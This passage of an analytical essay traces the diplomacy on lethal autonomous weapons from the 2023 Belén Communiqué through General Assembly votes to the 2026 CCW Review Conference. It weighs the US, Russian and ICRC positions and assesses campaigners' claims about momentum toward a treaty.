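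Signatories to the Dutch call worried that an army might put itself at a disadvantage by adopting artificial intelligence too late, or cause accidental harm by adopting it too early, without enough testing. The Netherlands published a list of 57 countries that had endorsed the call, but the United States had not yet said who might join its declaration.

Docherty and Wareham judged the Communiqué "significantly stronger" than both, which is fair if strength means asking for binding law. But the American declaration gives an army more to do immediately, such as testing its systems and looking for bias, while the Communiqué contains no comparable practices. The approaches are compatible in principle, because a state could adopt good practice now and also negotiate a treaty. Several states told the UN in 2024 that they saw voluntary measures as a stopgap until binding rules existed. The campaigners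 feared that governments opposed to a treaty would use voluntary measures to appear to be addressing the problem.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a new treaty have a serious legal argument. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks that are indiscriminate or would cause excessive harm to civilians, whatever the weapon. A weapon that can't be used within those rules is already illegal. The United States told the UN in 2024 that weapons able to select and engage targets had been in use for decades "without legal controversy". It cited the Aegis and Patriot defence systems and missiles that lock on to a target after launch. If existing law has been adequate for these systems, a new treaty needs some further justification.

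The United States also argued that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. It avoids the term "meaningful human control" because it thinks what matters is whether the weapon does what its commander intends. In its view, a computer may perform some tasks better than a person, and requiring manual control of them could make the weapon more dangerous. The United States and six allies had submitted draft articles to the GGE explaining how existing law applies. The articles follow what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which combines prohibitions and regulations, but they prohibit only weapons that humanitarian law already rules out.

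Russia went further, saying it saw "no convincing grounds" for any new restriction and that even rules of conduct were premature. It held that the official who orders an attack is responsible for it and that each state should decide for itself how people control its weapons. Russia also asserted that autonomous systems can make fewer errors than human operators, but presented this as common knowledge and cited no evidence.

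Supporters of a treaty can accept much of this. The ICRC (2026) wrote that binding rules were extremely urgent, but that they were meant to prevent the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban them all. Such a treaty could allow a Patriot battery to shoot down missiles under limits, so the American example is a poor argument against it. The example does count against a general ban on autonomy, but the governments at Belén did not request one.

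The ICRC's main reply, in its own 2024 submission, was that states disagree about what existing law requires. All weapon users must be able to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack, but governments disagree about what this means for autonomous weapons. New rules would make the limits clear to governments and manufacturers. The ICRC did not insist that a treaty use the words "human control", provided that it restricted a weapon's design and use enough to keep its effects under control. The American objection to the term therefore need not rule out a treaty, although the Belén Communiqué puts the term at the centre of the one it calls for.

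Enforcement is a weak point in the opponents' case. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of any new weapon. But as Russia pointed out, the protocol does not say how to conduct a review or require states to publish the result. Russia concluded that a common procedure for autonomous weapons would be futile, but a neighbouring state that has to trust an unpublished review might reasonably conclude that one would be useful.

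Humanitarian law also does not cover police misuse of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that these weapons threaten human rights in law enforcement as well as in war. Greater accuracy does not answer the objection that they violate human dignity either, though opponents of a ban can still say that some people's repugnance is not a good enough reason for states to outlaw a weapon that saves civilian lives.

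Opponents say it is too early to regulate autonomous weapons, and the UN and the Red Cross had still not confirmed any use of them on the battlefield when they renewed their appeal for rules in 2026, according to PBS News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The ICRC answers that rules are easier to agree before armies depend on a weapon, and cites the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before those weapons were widespread. The precedent shows that governments can add a specific ban to the general law without waiting for victims. But armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, and they expect much more from autonomy.

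## How Devoto and other campaigners presented the Communiqué, and what followed

The public record contains very little from Devoto about the Belén Communiqué. The best account of her views after the conference comes from La Marea's *La batalla contra los robots asesinos* ("The battle against killer robots"), a Spanish magazine report from the UN in New York. On 17 October 2023, Austria's delegation held a discussion there with three speakers from Stop Killer Robots' member organisations, and Devoto talked to the magazine during a break. She said the key demand was meaningful human control over weapon systems. In her view, the countries that resisted most had invested heavily in the weapons and saw an advantage in a soldier that does not sleep or get hungry and can withstand radiation and extreme temperatures.

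Devoto had answered much the same military argument in Buenos Aires in 2020, so her case had hardly changed. None of the remarks La Marea quotes are about Belén, although the General Assembly was about to consider a resolution from Costa Rica and its partners.

On 10 April 2024, Devoto briefed Paraguayan institutions online. The UN had asked governments and civil society that February for their views on autonomous weapons, and TEDIC brought together Paraguay's defence council, its defence and foreign ministries and the science committees of both houses of Congress to discuss the request. According to TEDIC, Devoto explained the ethical and social challenges and stressed the importance of Paraguay's role in the global debate. TEDIC does not quote her or say that she brought up the Communiqué, though it would have been an obvious text to raise with officials whose government had attended the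 conference.

Paraguay became more active that spring. TEDIC and other Paraguayan groups sent the UN a statement urging their government to negotiate a binding treaty. A deputy, Raúl Benítez, became the first Paraguayan parliamentarian to sign the campaign's pledge to support one, and the head of the defence council attended a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. TEDIC attributes Benítez's pledge to its own close work with state representatives, and Devoto's only documented part in these developments is one online session.

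### What her allies claimed

Other campaigners made much larger claims. Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote on 3 March 2023 that the Communiqué gave other regional groups a model they could follow. He also thought it made political work outside the CCW normal and brought Caribbean states into the conversation. He expected no major breakthrough at the GGE's upcoming meeting, but thought the group's stagnation would now contrast with "real political action".

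Ben Donaldson of UNA-UK said that momentum was growing "after 10 years of gridlock" in Geneva, and that "a clear majority of states" now supported "this route forward". He did not say how he had counted them. Only 70 of the UN's 193 members had joined the milder General Assembly statement of October 2022. By May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted more than 120 states that wanted a treaty, so Donaldson's claim may simply have been premature. UNA-UK also inferred that the 33 states would like to ban weapons that target humans, which goes further than the Communiqué.

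Both organisations were trying to create momentum as well as describe it. Moyes called the belief that political action is possible "a powerful force for change", which is a reason to sound confident in the first week. But their claims are specific enough to compare with later events.

### Copies in other regions

The Ibero-American text of March 2023 is the closest copy of the Communiqué and good evidence of the Communiqué's influence. It is weaker evidence that the model spread to other regions, because most of the governments that backed the text were Latin American.

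The same problem applies to the conference that the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) held in September 2023. CARICOM's member states belong to the region that had met at Belén. The conference does support Moyes's claim about Caribbean states, since they discussed autonomous weapons in a forum of their own within seven months of Belén.

Soka Gakkai International (2024) lists four organisers: itself, CARICOM's security agency, the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general and Stop Killer Robots. Two of them had been in Costa Rica that February. The campaign helped to repeat a format that had worked, which is a more modest kind of influence than one group of governments inspiring another.

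West Africa is a better test of the model because its governments had no part in the Belén text. In 2024, the member states of ECOWAS, the West African economic bloc, adopted their own declaration in favour of a binding treaty. This was the step that Moyes and UNA-UK had hoped for, taken by governments outside Latin America and the Caribbean. The declaration came after Belén and resembled it, but that does not prove that Belén prompted it. The West African governments had their own reasons to worry about new weapons reaching armed groups, and by then they could also cite a General Assembly resolution.

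### The General Assembly takes up the subject

States had begun to work outside the CCW before the Belén conference, as the joint statement of October 2022 shows. The clearest link between the Communiqué and later events is that Costa Rica cited it when announcing a resolution in September 2023. The Assembly has since adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons.

| Adopted | For | Against | Abstained | Argentina | Next step |
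|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | The Secretary-General collects views and writes a report |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained | "Further exchanges", with no set form |

The first resolution led to the letter that brought Devoto and the Paraguayan officials together, so the Assembly's work reached ministries that had played little part in the Geneva talks. But none of the three resolutions started negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2024) explained that the second did not do so because a few states, notably the United States, "vigorously opposed" it.

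That explanation complicates the campaigners' case for leaving Geneva. Supporters of a treaty could have tried to outvote the United States, but they seem to have preferred a milder text that would win more votes. Even where no state has a veto, governments may hesitate to start negotiating without the countries that have the most advanced weapons.

The consultations took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) reports that officials from 96 countries attended. Stop Killer Robots told the meeting that it marked "a turning point in global diplomacy". The Assembly had given the consultations a much more limited purpose, which was to consider the Secretary-General's report and improve states' understanding of the issues.

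The third resolution did not provide for another such meeting. It asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which returned the main task to the CCW talks in Geneva. After an earlier committee vote on the same text, Stop Killer Robots wrote in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that it was "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect most countries' wish to start negotiating urgently. The campaign described the text as a modest attempt to support the GGE without prejudging the result.

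Moyes was therefore about half right. States now routinely discuss autonomous weapons in the General Assembly and at regional meetings, and countries outside the CCW can take part. Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago were among the co-sponsors of the 2025 resolution. But governments have so far used these meetings to put pressure on the CCW rather than to replace it.

### Argentina drifts away

Latin American and Caribbean governments remained among the resolution's main backers. By the committee vote in November 2025, 12 of the 31 sponsors came from the region, including Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba and Mexico. In Geneva that September, 42 states told the GGE they were ready to "move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW", as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports. According to Stop Killer Robots' list, the 42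 included 39 parties to the convention, 12 of which were Latin American.

Argentina, Devoto's country, was not among them. This alone means little, since a government can agree with a joint statement and still not join it because it dislikes a phrase or its diplomats do not get approval from the capital in time. But Argentina had told the UN in 2024 that the CCW was the appropriate forum, and the statement called for negotiations there, so a dispute over where to negotiate is unlikely to explain its absence.

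Argentina's votes are better evidence. It supported the 2023 resolution, as the Argentine deputy Margarita Stolbizer recalled in *Proyecto de declaración* (2024), a draft declaration for the Chamber of Deputies. It also supported the 2024 resolution, according to the United Nations voting record, but abstained in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Javier Milei became president on 10 December 2023, before all three votes, so the change of government alone does not explain the timing of the abstention.

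On the same day, Argentina also abstained on a resolution about military artificial intelligence and was one of nine states to vote against a text demanding human control over nuclear command systems. Argentina, Israel and the United States cast the only votes against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Argentina's government was apparently pulling back from UN disarmament resolutions in general, and autonomous weapons may have been a small part of that decision.

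Devoto's network still had readers in Argentina. Stolbizer's draft asked the Chamber of Deputies to express deep concern about autonomous weapons, and its reasoning cites the 2020 paper that Muñoz and Díaz wrote for SEHLAC. The draft also asked the chamber to support the position that Argentina's ambassador, Carlos Foradori, had taken at the GGE earlier that year. He wanted regulation robust enough to keep machines from making people lose sight of the intrinsic value of human life. Foradori's position was much closer to the Belén Communiqué than an abstention is.

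Nicaragua also abstained in 2025, but no state in the region voted against the resolution. The region's governments have therefore largely stayed united behind the Belén position when voting on a general text, but have found this harder when asked to commit to starting negotiations.

### The last year in Geneva

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Several governments were still repeating that appeal two years later, according to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The GGE had the less ambitious task of agreeing on the elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. In March 2026 its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, said that states would realistically miss the 2026 deadline.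 He said they were struggling to reach consensus even on non-binding elements, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

The talks also took place in a bad year for disarmament. Several European countries had left the treaty banning antipersonnel mines because they felt threatened by Russia. The withdrawals weakened one of the campaigners' best precedents.

The GGE nevertheless adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch found some good in the report, which describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, affirms that people must exercise control and judgment for an attack to comply with humanitarian law, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. These provisions are more detailed than anything in the Belén Communiqué. But Russia and the United States, among others,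 weakened the text, and Human Rights Watch thought it did not reflect all the progress the group had made.

Support for negotiations had grown to 76 states by the end of that session. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, more than half of its members.

The parties met again from 16 to 21 November for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which could give the GGE's successor a new mandate. In a video message, Guterres asked them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *El intento de la ONU de regular los "robots asesinos"* (Gutiérrez, 2026). Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced that 98 countries supported such an instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

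The fullest account of the bargaining is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Magnus Løvold (2026), who advocates a treaty. Russia held up the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But by Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text in a UN draft.

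Supporters of a treaty made several concessions on Friday night. They first accepted "an instrument" with both binding and non-binding provisions, on the presumption that it would become a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. At around two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

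The governments at Belén had asked for both in a binding treaty. The current Geneva text contains no commitment to any of this, though it does not rule it out.

News reports described the result differently. Gutiérrez's headline called it a deadlock. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) emphasised that the talks would continue, and Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported both the two-year extension and the lack of any commitment to binding rules. "Deadlock" is accurate for the question of a treaty, but the parties' agreement now calls for them to write an instrument. For years, the GGE had only been allowed to discuss what one might contain. Russia and the United States can still each prevent the instrument from becoming binding or being finished.

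States had not begun to negotiate a treaty with less than six weeks of 2026 left, so the Secretary-General's target can no longer be met. UNA-UK's claim of momentum is accurate if it refers to the number of governments that want a treaty, but the gridlock in Geneva has not ended. More than half the parties there were in favour and still could not get the word "negotiate" into the text.

Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to act elsewhere. Moyes had said in 2023 that Belén made working elsewhere normal, but regional declarations and informal consultations are much easier to organise than treaty negotiations that Russia and the United States might boycott. The governments that want a treaty avoided the risk of a boycott in the General Assembly in 2024, and would need to accept it.
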